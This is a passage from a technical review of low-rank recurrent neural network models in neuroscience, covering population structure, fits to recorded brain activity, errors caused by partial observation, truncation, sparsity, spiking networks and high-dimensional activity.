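Suppose each neuron has a position s, and the positions are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The gain at position s is 0.5 + 0.4s in context A and 0.5 − 0.4s in context B. The covariance of n with the input vector at that position is (1 + 3.75s)/2 for signal A and (1 − 3.75s)/2 for signal B. In each context, averaging the product of gain and covariance over all neurons gives a coupling of 0.5 for the relevant signal and zero for the irrelevant one, so the network switches between contexts even though its neurons don't form groups.

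Resampling this network from a single Gaussian would destroy the relation between gain and covariance and make the two couplings equal. If we instead divide the neurons at s = 0, the two halves have average gains of 0.7 and 0.3 in context A, and networks resampled from them would have couplings of about 0.44 and 0.06 and perform well. The resampling test would therefore give a minimum of two populations even though the neurons lie on a continuum. Silencing one half would mainly impair performance in one context, so the inactivation test would not reveal the error either.

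The same doubt applies to the auditory cortex. Barbosa and colleagues grouped neurons by whether a difference in firing was statistically significant, and such a threshold would produce groups even if the differences formed a continuous distribution rather than clusters.

The 2020 abstract by Dubreuil and colleagues states that flexible tasks required networks "to be organized into several sub-populations", but the 2022 version says they require only a non-random structure that can be described in terms of several subpopulations. Their test supports only the weaker statement. It shows that a single Gaussian cannot reproduce the network and that a mixture of a few Gaussians is a sufficient description. Such a description may be all we need to predict the effect of silencing neurons. Whether the populations are discrete matters more for biology, because discrete populations, unlike a continuum,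 might correspond to cell types with their own genes or anatomy.

*Finding clues to circuit structure in population dynamics and single-neuron selectivity* (2026), a commentary on later circuit models by Pezon and colleagues, states that low-dimensional activity can arise in circuits whose neurons have anything from ordered to fully random selectivity. To decide between discrete groups and a continuum, researchers would have to compare a mixture model with a continuous model of the same loadings, or look for a gap in the distribution of gains.

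### Would other networks have the same populations?

The number of populations varies even among networks that solve the same task. Dubreuil and colleagues trained one network on the context-dependent task with different training settings, and it had four populations. Three each controlled one effective coupling, and the fourth contained neurons that did not take part. The two populations listed in the table are therefore a minimum, and a particular network or brain may use more.

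Tolmachev and Engel (2025) report in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* that the choice of activation function φ also influences the shape of a trained network's trajectories, the selectivity of its neurons and the arrangement of its fixed points. Many researchers had assumed that this choice did not affect the solution.

The choice of activation function can affect whether populations differ in their centers or only in their shapes, because it determines how a cue can change a population's average gain. With the hyperbolic tangent, a cue can lower the gain just by widening the spread of the population's currents. This wouldn't work with the rectified linear function, another common choice, which is zero for negative currents and rises with slope 1 for positive ones. Each neuron's gain is then 0 or 1, so if the currents have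 a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, half the neurons are active and the average gain is 0.5 however widely the currents spread. To lower the average gain to 0.1, the cue would have to shift the mean current to 1.28 standard deviations below zero. Populations in such a network would have different centers on the cue axes, whereas with the hyperbolic tangent they can share a center and differ only in shape.

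The two functions also lead to opposite predictions for recordings. With rectified linear neurons, the population that passes on the relevant signal fires more before the stimulus, because the other population is mostly silent. In the auditory cortex, the population passing on the relevant signal fired less, which favors a mechanism in which gain falls as activity rises. This doesn't show that the neurons saturate, since Barbosa and colleagues suggest that synapses that weaken with use, or the balance between excitation and inhibition, could have the same effect.

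According to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), gradient descent is so strongly biased toward simple solutions that different networks trained on the same neuroscience task can end up with effectively the same minimal one. Finding the same neuron populations in a hundred trained networks therefore doesn't provide a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Brains learn differently and may not have the same bias.

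### Selecting the signal at a later stage

Networks that make the same choices can select the relevant signal at different points. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* (Zhang, Feng and Min) compares two possible mechanisms. In input modulation, the context changes the activity pattern that a signal evokes. In selection vector modulation, the context leaves that pattern unchanged but alters how the recurrent connections process it.

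They found that a rank-one network can use only input modulation. To see why, consider small changes δr in the firing rates. If **D** is the diagonal matrix of the neurons' gains and I is the input vector of a signal u, they follow

τ dδr/dt = −δr + **D**m(nᵀδr)/N + **D**I u.

The recurrent connections project the rates onto the same vector n in every context. The context changes only the gains, which in turn change the pattern **D**I that the signal evokes. The gating in the worked example is therefore input modulation.

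This classification depends on describing the network by its firing rates. The equation for small changes in the input currents is

τ dδx/dt = −δx + m(nᵀ**D**δx)/N + I u.

Now the input pattern I is fixed, and the context changes the vector **D**n onto which it is projected. Both descriptions give the same effective coupling, nᵀ**D**I/N, so two studies may disagree about the mechanism because they chose different variables.

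With more components, the context can also change how the network reads out its firing rates. Suppose signals A and B first activate their own components, κ₂ and κ₃, and both drive κ₁, which accumulates the evidence. If the gains set the couplings from κ₂ and κ₃ to κ₁ at 0.45 and 0.05, the network makes nearly the same choices as the rank-one example. The main difference is that evidence reaches κ₁ about τ later. Zhang and colleagues show that the classical analysis of neural dynamics cannot distinguish the candidate mechanisms.

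This weakens the case for one part of the original account. Low-rank fits start from the smallest rank that reproduces the data, and a rank-one fit excludes selection vector modulation from the start. If a circuit uses a mixture of both mechanisms, such a fit would attribute all of the selection to the inputs. This objection is weaker against the claim that several populations are needed. In the example with three components, the two couplings to κ₁ also have to change in opposite directions, which a single shared gain cannot achieve, and Dubreuil and colleagues' tests at higher rank support the same conclusion. Adding a second or third component changes which couplings the populations control.

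## What do low-rank fits to recorded brain activity show?

The studies of auditory cortex in the previous section compared recordings with a network trained on a task. Researchers can also fit low-rank networks directly to recorded activity, but brains are harder to fit than artificial networks. Electrodes pick up only a small fraction of a circuit's neurons, spikes vary from trial to trial, and other brain areas send input that nobody measures. The true connections are usually unknown, so even when a fit reproduces the recorded activity well, researchers usually can't check its weights.

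### One component for two monkeys

Valente and colleagues applied LINT, the method they had tested on artificial networks, to the recordings by Mante, Sussillo and colleagues. These come from the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in eye movements. Two macaques watched moving colored dots, and a cue told them whether to report the direction of motion or the color. The 72 conditions combined the two contexts with different strengths of motion and color. Valente and colleagues left out eight random conditions during fitting and used them as a test:

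| | Monkey A | Monkey F |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded neurons | 727 | 574 |
| R² of the rank-one fit | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Neurons with small loadings | 570 (78%) | 389 (68%) |

Adding components barely improved the fits. The rank-one networks could also perform the task with an added linear readout, although LINT had trained them only to match the activity. As in the artificial networks, activity along the output vector encoded the choice.

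The held-out conditions are a fairly easy test because they lie among similar conditions used to fit the network. The fits also leave a third or more of the variance unexplained. Valente and colleagues acknowledge that mTDR, a purely statistical method, can fit the same data better, but it does not identify a dynamical system that generates the activity.

The loadings were heavy-tailed, meaning that a few neurons had very large loadings. Their excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian distribution, ranged from 4.9 to 62.7. Silencing all neurons with small loadings did not significantly affect the model's performance, so Valente and colleagues suggest that a minority of neurons supports the computation.

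They also note that the heavy tails resemble those of real synaptic strengths. But a neuron's loading on m mainly reflects how strongly its activity varies with the choice. If a few neurons respond much more strongly than the rest, the fit needs heavy-tailed output loadings regardless of how synaptic strengths are distributed. The silencing took place only in the model, so it does not show that a monkey could perform the task without these neurons.

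### How the preprocessing favors a low rank

Before fitting, Valente and colleagues smoothed the spikes and averaged each neuron's activity over the correct trials of each condition. They had to combine neurons from different sessions because the original experiment had not recorded them simultaneously. They then projected the activity onto its 12 leading principal components and subtracted each neuron's average time course across conditions.

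The projection limits the rank that any fit could need. Twelve components are always enough to reproduce activity that stays within 12 dimensions, by an argument like the earlier one for low-dimensional firing rates. This does not explain why one component was nearly as good. The projection also affects R², since the fit does not have to account for the variance that the projection removes.

Subtracting the average time course could matter more. If all conditions share a gradual rise in activity, a network would need an extra component or an extra input to produce it. The subtraction removes this rise before the fit and also changes the neurons' apparent gains. A neuron whose current varies between 1.8 and 2.2 across conditions is near saturation, with a gain of about 0.07. After the subtraction, its current varies between −0.2 and 0.2, where the gain is close to 1. We should be careful about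 inferring gain-based populations from such a fit.

The assumed inputs further lower the rank the fit needs. Valente and colleagues gave the network two signals and two context cues, which can account for four dimensions of activity without any recurrent connections. They also assumed that the choice arises within the recorded area. If another area made the choice and sent it to the frontal eye field, a rank-one fit could still generate the choice signal along m. The result is best read as showing that, given these four inputs, one recurrent component captures most of the trial-averaged, condition-dependent activity that a low-rank network can capture.

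### Fitting single trials

LINT compares each trajectory with a deterministic simulation, which works poorly for noisy single trials. For example, two runs of the same noisy oscillator gradually drift out of phase, so a model with exactly the right connections would have a large squared error because its noise was different.

In *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, Pals and colleagues therefore estimate the noise along with the connectivity. In discrete time steps, their model is

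κ(t+1) = F(κ(t)) + noise,

where F contains the decay and the recurrent drive of a low-rank network. A second equation gives the probability of the recorded data y(t) for each value of κ(t). For spikes, this can be a Poisson distribution, which describes random counts.

Since κ is hidden, they track it with sequential Monte Carlo, which uses many simultaneous guesses called particles. At each time step, the method does the following:

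1. Resample the particles, so that those with high weights are copied and those with low weights tend to disappear.
2. Propose a new κ for each particle, using both the network's prediction and the new data.
3. Reweight each particle by the probability of its new κ and the data under the model, divided by the probability of proposing that κ.

In the second step, the more certain source counts for more. If the network predicts κ = 1.0 with variance 0.1 and the estimate from the data is 1.4 with variance 0.3, the proposals center on 1.1. Multiplying the average weights from all steps gives an estimate of how probable the whole recording is under the model. Training uses backpropagation to increase the expected logarithm of this estimate, which is a lower bound on the true log-likelihood.

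In tests on simulated low-rank networks, the method recovered both the dynamics and the amount of noise. Pals and colleagues then applied it to one minute of human EEG, electrical activity recorded from 64 electrodes on the scalp. The stochastic network matched the accuracy of an earlier deterministic method while using three dynamical variables instead of 16 and 3,920 parameters instead of 17,952. Pals and colleagues suggest that a deterministic model can reproduce irregular activity only through complicated chaos, whereas a stochastic model can reproduce it with simple dynamics and noise. The rank of a fit therefore depends on which part of the activity is modeled as noise. Each EEG electrode picks up the combined activity of a very large number of neurons, so the components of this fit do not describe connections between individual neurons.

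The other data sets consist of spikes. A rank-three network fitted to recordings from rat hippocampus generated realistic firing statistics. Its collective variables oscillated at the same frequency as the local field potential, a measure of summed electrical activity that was not used in the fit. The network generated this rhythm without external input, so the rhythm had to come from its recurrent connections. The matching frequency does not show that the rat's rhythm arises the same way. A rank-five network fitted to recordings from a macaque's motor and premotor cortex received the target position as input and predicted reach velocity with an R² of 0.90. It could also generate plausible activity for reach directions missing from the data.

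### Finding every fixed point

A fitted network's fixed points show which states it can hold. Numerical searches can miss some of these points, but Pals and colleagues prove that an exhaustive search is feasible if φ is piecewise linear, like the rectified linear function.

In a network of 100 such neurons, each neuron is either above or below its threshold, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. The equations are linear within each combination, but checking them all is impossible. If the network has rank two, its state lies in a plane, and each neuron's threshold is a line across that plane. A hundred lines divide a plane into at most

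1 + 100 + (100 × 99)/2 = 5,051

regions. For each region, we solve two linear equations and keep the solution if it lies inside the region. This finds every fixed point.

Pals and colleagues used this approach on a rank-two network trained to remember an angle. The apparent ring attractor contained discrete fixed points, and they counted 17 in the whole network. An approximate search with the same number of matrix inversions generally missed some of them. But the computation needed for the exact search grows roughly as Nᴿ, where N is the number of neurons and R is the rank. With 100 neurons and rank five, there can be about 79 million regions.

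### Low-rank networks and latent linear systems

Neuroscientists often describe the same kind of data with a latent linear dynamical system, in which a few hidden variables follow linear dynamics and the recorded activity is a noisy readout of them. This looks much like a linear low-rank network:

| Model | Dynamics | Recorded activity |
|---|---|---|
| Latent linear system | κ(t+1) = Aκ(t) + noise | y(t) = Cκ(t) + separate noise |
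| Linear low-rank network | y(t+1) = Jy(t) + noise | y(t) itself |

Valente, Ostojic and Pillow compare the two models in *Probing the relationship between linear dynamical systems and low-rank recurrent neural network models* (2021). The models differ in what happens to noise. Noise in one of the network's neurons can reach other neurons and affect later activity, while the latent system's separate readout noise has no further effect.

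As a result, once we know the network's current activity, its past activity does not help us predict its future. This is called the Markov property. The recorded activity of a latent system generally lacks it, because one noisy snapshot leaves the hidden state uncertain and earlier snapshots reduce that uncertainty. We can convert a latent system into a low-rank network only when one snapshot is enough, either because there are so many neurons that the readout noise averages out or because that noise is perpendicular to the latent space.

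A linear network of rank R can always be converted the other way, into a latent system with at most 2R variables. The factor of two is there because noise along the selection vectors affects the next step even if it lies outside the span of the output vectors, so we may have to track activity along both sets. For example, in a rank-one network with perpendicular m and n, one variable describes the activity along n, and a second describes the activity along m that the first variable drives.

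This conversion does not work for non-linear networks, which is one reason Pals and colleagues restrict the recurrent noise to the output vectors. The distinction also matters when only some of a network's neurons are recorded. The activity of this subset does not have the Markov property, because the missing neurons carry information about future activity. Valente, Ostojic and Pillow conclude that a latent linear system describes the subset better than a network of only the recorded neurons.

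### Connectivity that changes between trials

All these fits use one connectivity matrix for the whole recording. In *JEDI*, Jamkhandi and colleagues instead train a second network that generates the output and selection vectors for each trial from a short list of learned numbers, the context vector. All trials share this second network, so the method can show which trials have similar dynamics.

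In a test on simulated data, the low-rank version generalized better between related conditions than a version that generated unrestricted matrices. However, the comparison favored the low-rank version because it was set to rank five, the same rank as the simulated network.

Jamkhandi and colleagues then analyzed recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of monkeys reaching for eight targets. While the monkeys prepared to move, most eigenvalues of the fitted matrices indicated stable dynamics. During the reach, groups of eigenvalues moved close to the edge of stability. The unrestricted version did not show this change.

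Such changes may not reflect changes in connectivity, as one of their own simulations shows. They drove a network with sine waves of different frequencies while keeping its connections fixed. The imaginary parts of the fitted eigenvalues still grew with the frequency, because the fitted model had no external input and had to reproduce the driven oscillations with recurrent connections. A change in input between preparation and movement could affect the monkey fits in the same way.

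### How unrecorded neurons can mislead a fit

Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) raise the most serious objection to such fits in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*. They simulated two linear circuits that add up an input over time. The first is a line attractor, in which one activity pattern sustains itself. The second is a feedforward chain, in which each pattern excites the next and none excites itself. The chain holds its input only while the signal passes through it, and all its eigenvalues are zero.

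Qian and colleagues recorded 5 percent of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a latent linear system with five variables. Both fits reproduced the activity extremely well. In both, the slowest time constant was more than 64 times as long as the next one, which indicated a line attractor, although the chain does not have one.

A model with few variables cannot contain a long chain, so it can produce a long memory only through strong self-feedback. A rank-one network has no other way to accumulate evidence, so the fits to the monkey recordings could not have revealed a chain even if the frontal eye field contained one. Choosing the smallest rank that explains the activity strengthens the bias toward self-feedback.

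Low-rank circuits can mislead a fit too. For a linear network driven by equal, independent noise in every neuron, Qian and colleagues show that a very long recording gives the estimate

Ĵ = PJSPᵀ(PSPᵀ)⁻¹.

Here S is the covariance of the full network's activity, and P selects the recorded neurons. If we record every neuron, P is the identity matrix and the estimate is correct.

We can apply this formula to a large network with one component whose output and selection vectors are perpendicular. It has no self-feedback, so its only non-zero singular value says nothing about how long activity lasts. If that singular value is 20 and we record a random sample of neurons, we get:

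| Neurons recorded | Largest eigenvalue of the fit | Slowest time constant of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | τ |
| 50% | 0.66 | 2.9τ |
| 10% | 0.90 | 10τ |
| 5% | 0.88 | 8.6τ |

Noise along n drives much larger activity along m, so activity along m changes smoothly from one moment to the next. The weak activity along n is hard to detect in a small sample of neurons, so the fitted model wrongly accounts for the smooth changes along m with self-feedback. The estimated matrix still has rank one, so requiring a low rank would not prevent this error.

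The error depends on the component's strength. If the singular value were 1 instead of 20, the fitted eigenvalue would be only about 0.04 when we record 10 percent of the neurons. But in a network of 1,000 neurons, a singular value of 20 corresponds to typical weights of about 0.02, so it doesn't require exceptionally strong synapses.

In simulations, Qian and colleagues recorded 5 percent of the neurons in networks of this type. From these recordings, a rank-two network appeared to have a line attractor, and a rank-three network appeared to have a plane of nearly stable states. Non-linear networks produced more severe errors, including oscillations and stable states that the original networks did not have. Four fitting methods, including backpropagation through time and FORCE, produced false oscillations. Adding hidden units to represent the missing neurons did not solve the problem.

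Partial recordings do not always mislead. Qian and colleagues prove that if the connectivity matrix is symmetric, a fit to some of the neurons cannot overestimate the longest time constant. An approximate line attractor in such a network also looks like one when most neurons are missing from the recording. This may help explain why LINT worked with about 1 percent of the neurons in an artificial network whose rank-one fit accumulated evidence through self-feedback. That test could not show whether LINT would work on a feedforward circuit.

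### Ways to detect the wrong mechanism

Some errors can be detected from the recordings. In the example with 10 percent of the neurons, the true activity along the recorded part of m is almost uncorrelated with its value 5τ earlier (0.04). In simulations of the fitted network, the correlation would be 0.64. Comparing freely generated activity with the data over long delays can therefore reveal an error that short-term predictions miss. Pals and colleagues make this kind of comparison when they check the power spectra of their fits.

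A model can reconstruct neural activity accurately and still have the wrong dynamics. The *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* therefore provides data from simulated circuits with known dynamics, which can be used to measure how often a fitting method makes this error. Good results on these circuits don't guarantee that a fit to brain recordings is correct, because a brain may differ from every circuit in the benchmark.

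Kim and colleagues address the missing neurons by treating the recorded ones as a sample from a larger circuit. Their method, Connector, first fits an ordinary low-rank network. It then estimates the distribution of the output and input loadings, draws as many new neurons as desired from that distribution, and uses regression to find selection loadings that reproduce the collective variables. They applied it to recordings from the frontal cortex of rats making decisions. The result doesn't depend on a single connectivity matrix, but it keeps the dynamics of the first fit. If that fit has an attractor where the real circuit has a chain, every network drawn from the distribution will have the same error.

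Anatomical data can rule out some wrong mechanisms, as the zebrafish simulation in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* showed. The most direct test is to stimulate the circuit. In the example above, a push along m fades with time constant τ in the real network but ten times more slowly in the fit.

Qian and colleagues point to an experiment in which O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues used light to stimulate neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys. Models with unrestricted weights did not readily predict the responses, while low-rank models captured the activity's rapid return to a low-dimensional set of states. This is stronger evidence for low-rank structure than a good fit to undisturbed activity. It's still unclear how precisely an experimenter would have to target the stimulation to tell a line attractor from a feedforward chain.

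Researchers can also include stimulation in the fit. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) does this with data that include recordings from electrodes inside the human brain, excluding the channels being stimulated. Under certain conditions, such data determine the hidden state up to an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant shift. Even then, researchers must choose how to split the dynamics into individual components.

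## What does a low-rank description leave out?

A low-rank fit to a recording keeps a few components and treats the rest of the activity as noise. In a trained network, we can delete the remaining components and measure what the network loses, as Hawes and Nolan did in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*. A few components were enough for the main activity pattern, but nearly perfect behavior required more than two hundred.

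### An agent that has to track its location

In the main task, an agent moves along a track 200 units long, with a reward zone between 95 and 105. At each step it either stops or moves forward by a random distance, which the network then receives as the agent's speed. Stopping in the zone earns a reward. On half of the trials, a cue signals when the agent is in the zone. On the rest, the network has to work out the agent's location by adding up its speeds, which is known as path integration.

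Hawes and Nolan trained dense networks by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase reward. Their main example has 512 rectified linear neurons, followed by four feedforward layers that help choose the action.

The first two principal components of this network's activity encoded location and controlled the agent's behavior. The agent never stopped when Hawes and Nolan held these components at values for a place far from the zone, but it stopped all along the track when they used the values for the zone.

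The output vectors of the two largest singular components closely matched these two directions. Activity along them carried location but almost no information about speed. Hawes and Nolan then truncated the connectivity matrix, with these results:

| Goal | Components needed |
|---|---|
| Over 75% of rewards at the trained speeds | 5 |
| Over 99% of rewards at the trained speeds | at least 224 |
| Accurate stops without a cue at unfamiliar speeds | more than 128 |

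With five components, the agent's first stop without a cue was usually in the zone, but it stopped too often afterward. With too few components, the agent overshot the zone or never stopped at half the trained speeds, and it stopped too early at twice the trained speeds. These errors suggest that its location estimate reacted too strongly to speed. An agent that only counted its steps would make the opposite errors.

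### How weak components correct strong ones

To find the source of these errors, Hawes and Nolan moved the agent at a constant speed and then changed the speed for a single step. In the intact network, activity in the two leading components was immediately too high or too low, depending on the location, but it returned to the expected value one step later. When they truncated the network to two components just before this correction, activity missed the expected value. Keeping four components reduced the error, but matching the intact network required more than 224.

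They also computed the overlaps between all 512 components, which form a 512-by-512 overlap matrix, and set selected entries to zero. At half speed and without a cue, this had the following effects:

| Entries set to zero | Reward |
|---|---|
| Self-feedback of component 1 or 2 | falls to 0% |
| Self-feedback of component 4 or a later one | does not change |
| Influence of later components on component 1 or 2 | falls quickly to 0% as more entries go |
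| Influence of other components on a later one | stays above 99% |

Hawes and Nolan conclude that two strong components track location, while many weak ones together correct their errors.

The output vectors in a singular value decomposition are perpendicular, so the later components add no input current along the first two. Within a single step, they can affect activity in the first two only through the rectification. For example, suppose two neurons each receive a current of 1, and another component adds 2 to the first and −2 to the second. The currents become 3 and −1, which still average 1. After rectification the rates are 3 and 0, so the average rate rises from 1 to 1.5.

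The entries in the third row of the table are overlaps between the selection vectors of the leading components and the output vectors of the later ones. Setting them to zero removes parts of the two leading selection vectors but leaves every later component in place. This test shows that the leading components must read activity outside their own two dimensions. External input and the rectification also contribute to that activity, so the test doesn't show that the later components generate all of it.

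Hawes and Nolan found a similar division of functions among components in a maze task, where one of five context signals told the agent which zone held the reward. They trained one network and tested it in a single context. With 16 components, it earned the maximum reward on trials with a cue, and with 64 it also did so on trials without a cue. But at 64 components its routes were still much less efficient than the intact network's, and its activity encoded location less accurately. Truncating to two components before a single step also raised the error in the first component from below 0.2 to above 1.

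### Does the task need hundreds of components?

Hawes and Nolan obtained all their low-rank networks by truncation and did not train or fit one. Truncation removes connections that the rest of the network has adapted to, so the network may fail because it is no longer properly calibrated, even if a different low-rank network could do the task. Poor calibration can hurt performance even when no component is removed. In another of their tests, multiplying all recurrent weights by 1.1 reduced reward to 12.8 percent without changing any vector's direction.

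Random initial weights may also account for some of the weak components. Training started from a random matrix, and the leading components may have adapted to it, as they did in the networks of Schuessler and colleagues. Hawes and Nolan truncated the full trained matrix, so their results do not show how many components training added.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests a much lower number. At every step, Hawes and Nolan kept the first k principal components of the activity and held the others at their averages. Both the next step and the layers that choose the action used this simplified activity. As in the earlier argument about low-dimensional firing rates, this has the same effect as replacing J with JP, where P projects the rates onto the k components, apart from a constant input and an adjustment to the readout. JP has rank at most k.

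With k = 15, the agent earned more than 99 percent of rewards at the trained speeds, with and without a cue. A rank-15 matrix was therefore enough, whereas truncation needed at least 224 components. Hawes and Nolan don't draw this conclusion about rank, but it follows from their procedure. They report that at unfamiliar speeds, the agent needed more than 35 principal components to reach 99 percent.

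The evidence for a low rank is also broader than the evidence against it. The paper reports training 162 networks that differed in size, activation function, number of layers and random seed, and restricting the activity in this way had similar effects in the 92 that learned the task. The paper shows the truncation results for only one representative network per task.

Even when activity is low-dimensional, a dimension that explains little of the variance can have a large effect on performance. The sixth principal component explained only 4.1 percent of the variance, but holding it constant reduced reward without a cue by 93 percent. A low-rank fit that stops adding components when the explained variance levels off could miss a dimension like this.

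For the one-dimensional task, we can even write down a rank-one solution. Suppose the neurons come in pairs whose loadings are equal in size but opposite in sign. One member of each pair is active when the other is silent, so together they respond linearly. If m and n have an overlap of 2, half of it acts at any moment. The feedback is then exactly 1, and if the speed input has the same pattern as m, each step gives

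new κ = old κ + speed.

This holds at any speed. The network also receives a signal at both ends of the track, which can silence all neurons and reset κ before each run. The reward signal can push κ past the zone so that the agent moves on, and the later layers can turn κ into a decision to stop. Path integration on a track does not require high rank, although reinforcement learning may rarely find a low-rank solution.

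To learn whether the maze needs high rank, or whether training on either task tends to require it, we would have to train networks of fixed rank with the same neurons, inputs and learning algorithm as the dense networks, and include half and double speed in the test without retraining. If networks of rank 10 matched the dense ones, the hundreds of components would be a property of the dense solution. If they failed, it could still be because learning is harder at low rank, especially since only about half of the dense networks learned the track task. Fitting low-rank networks to the dense network's activity would help separate these explanations, because it does not require finding the solution through rewards.

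### Deleting connections at random

Deviations from low rank do much less harm when they are random and the components have not adapted to them. In the cortex, each neuron receives connections from only a small fraction of the others. Herbert and Ostojic (2022) imitated this in *The impact of sparsity in low-rank recurrent neural networks* by deleting a fraction s of the connections in a rank-one network at random. The resulting matrix generally has full rank, because its columns are no longer multiples of each other.

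The sparse matrix equals (1 − s) times the original matrix plus a remainder whose entries average zero. It has one eigenvalue from the original component, the outlier, and a disc of others around zero. If the loadings on m and n have variance σ², these are

outlier = (1 − s) × overlap and radius of the disc = σ²√(s(1 − s)/N).

The second formula assumes that a standard rule for random matrices applies to the remainder, and simulations agreed with it. For 1,000 neurons, a variance of 16 and an overlap of 4, the formulas give the values below. The last two columns show the values when the remaining connections are strengthened to compensate for the missing ones.

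| Connections deleted | Outlier | Radius | Outlier, compensated | Radius, compensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.15 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 0.05 | 4 | 5.0 |

Without compensation, the outlier falls below 1 once three quarters of the connections are deleted, and the network can no longer sustain activity. With compensation, the network still has two stable states at 90 percent deletion because the outlier is well outside the disc. At 99 percent, the disc's radius exceeds the outlier and the activity becomes chaotic. The compensated radius is σ²√(s/C), where s is the fraction of connections deleted and C is the number of inputs each neuron has left. In a very sparse network, s is close to 1, so the radius depends mainly on C.

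Without external input, the sparse network therefore has the same types of activity that Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic found in networks with a low-rank part and a separate random part. The two kinds of network differ when input drives the activity. Herbert and Ostojic tested a component without self-feedback, whose selection vector overlapped with the input. Adding a random matrix left the activity along m unchanged and spread the rest over more dimensions. Deleting connections weakened the component itself, which reduced the activity along m toward zero. With more deletions, the number of dimensions first rose above that of a comparable random network and then fell.

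They also built a rank-one network of 2,000 neurons that had to report whether the average of a noisy signal was above a threshold. It worked with only 200 inputs per neuron, which meant 90 percent of the connections were missing. Changing the number of inputs per neuron shifted the threshold, but adjusting the overlap to keep the outlier constant prevented this.

These networks had a single component, and the deletions did not depend on the connections' strength or function. The results therefore don't show that a trained network with several components would tolerate the same losses.

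### Neurons that emit spikes

Cimeša and colleagues replaced the continuous rates of the standard model with spikes. They simulated 12,500 neurons whose voltage rises and falls with their input. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and the voltage resets. Each neuron received random connections from 1,250 others, 80 percent of them excitatory.

The study added a low-rank matrix to this network, with entries typically about 3 microvolts, compared with 100 microvolts for each random excitatory connection. It then estimated each neuron's firing rate by averaging its spikes over about 100 milliseconds, and used principal component analysis to check whether activity followed the directions that the rate theory predicts.

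In tests, an input perpendicular to the selection vector produced activity only along the input vector, while an input that overlapped with the selection vector also produced activity along m. A rank-one network had two stable states with different patterns but the same average firing rate, so the average alone would not have distinguished them. Rank-two networks oscillated or drifted slowly along a ring, depending on their overlap matrix. The output of a rank-one network indicated the sign of a noisy signal.

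The agreement broke down when Cimeša and colleagues averaged spikes over windows shorter than about 10 milliseconds. Fluctuations shared by the whole population then dominated, and activity spread over many dimensions. Part of the reason is that short windows contain few spikes. A neuron that fires 20 times per second emits two spikes in 100 milliseconds but usually none in 10.

The rate theory worked even when the neurons were partly synchronized, and when the random connections were absent and each neuron fired almost periodically. It had been expected to work only when neurons fire irregularly and independently.

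The low-rank part gave each neuron both excitatory and inhibitory connections, which violates Dale's law. In one test, Cimeša and colleagues therefore deleted the low-rank entries wherever the random matrix had no connection. The remaining entries were too weak to change the sign of any existing connection, so the whole network satisfied Dale's law. Its responses to input still followed the predicted directions.

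They did not test very sparse firing, where each neuron responds to a stimulus with only a few spikes, whose exact timing may carry information. As in the sparsity tests, the random connections were independent of the low-rank part. A spiking network trained on a task might depend much more on its random connections.

### High-dimensional activity from two variables

Activity recorded from large numbers of neurons in the mouse visual cortex spreads over a great many dimensions. This doesn't necessarily contradict low-rank theory, which limits the dimensions of the input currents but not those of the firing rates.

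Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues (2025) solve an example exactly in *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics*. Each neuron has a random angle θ on a ring, and the connection from neuron j to neuron i is proportional to cos(θᵢ − θⱼ − Δ), where Δ is a constant shift. The cosine of a difference is a sum of two products, so the connectivity matrix has rank two. The function φ is a step, so each neuron is either silent or fully active.

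For suitable constants, the two collective variables move around a circle at constant speed. Each neuron is active for half of each turn, so its firing rate is a square wave. A square wave is a sum of sine waves at odd multiples of the basic frequency, and each frequency adds two dimensions to the population's activity. The first pair of dimensions contains 81 percent of the variance, the second 9 percent and the third 3 percent.

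The number of dimensions in this activity depends on how we count them. Capturing 99 percent of the variance takes 41 dimensions, while the participation ratio is exactly 3. The currents have two dimensions, and a single number, the phase of the cycle, describes the whole state.

Schmutz and colleagues also propose a general formula for neurons that read d latent variables through random weights. The variance in the n-th dimension falls as n to the power −α, with

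α = 1 + (2p + 1)/(d − 1).

Here p is 0 for a step function and 1 for the rectified linear function. The formula is a conjecture that agreed with simulations. Earlier recordings of spontaneous activity gave an α of about 1.14, which would fit about 8 latent variables if the neurons follow a step function, or about 22 if they are rectified linear. We therefore can't infer how many variables generate the activity from the spread of variance alone.

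High-dimensional activity can also come from the connections. According to *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), the dimension of this activity depends only on the variance of the connection strengths and the number of dominant rank-one components. This connectivity structure may be undetectable in the activity of single neurons.

To estimate the number of latent variables in the mouse visual cortex, Schmutz and colleagues trained a network to predict one group of neurons from another through a few variables. Each predicted neuron applied a simple non-linear function to a weighted sum of these variables. They compared this model with a purely linear one and counted the variables needed for 95 percent of the explainable variance:

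| Condition | Non-linear model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Moving gratings | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| No stimulus | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Natural images | 93.9 | 48.0 |

For gratings, the non-linear model needed far fewer variables than the linear model, as the ring example would suggest. Schmutz and colleagues conclude that non-linear neurons also create the extra dimensions in spontaneous activity, but the evidence there is weaker because the linear model needed almost as few variables. For natural images, the linear model's count is misleadingly low because it explained less of the variance.

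The high count for natural images may partly reflect limited data, and Schmutz and colleagues acknowledge that a model with fewer variables might exist. Even if the count is right, the recurrent connections could still be low-rank, because natural images differ in many ways and each independent input pattern can add a dimension to the currents in a low-rank network.
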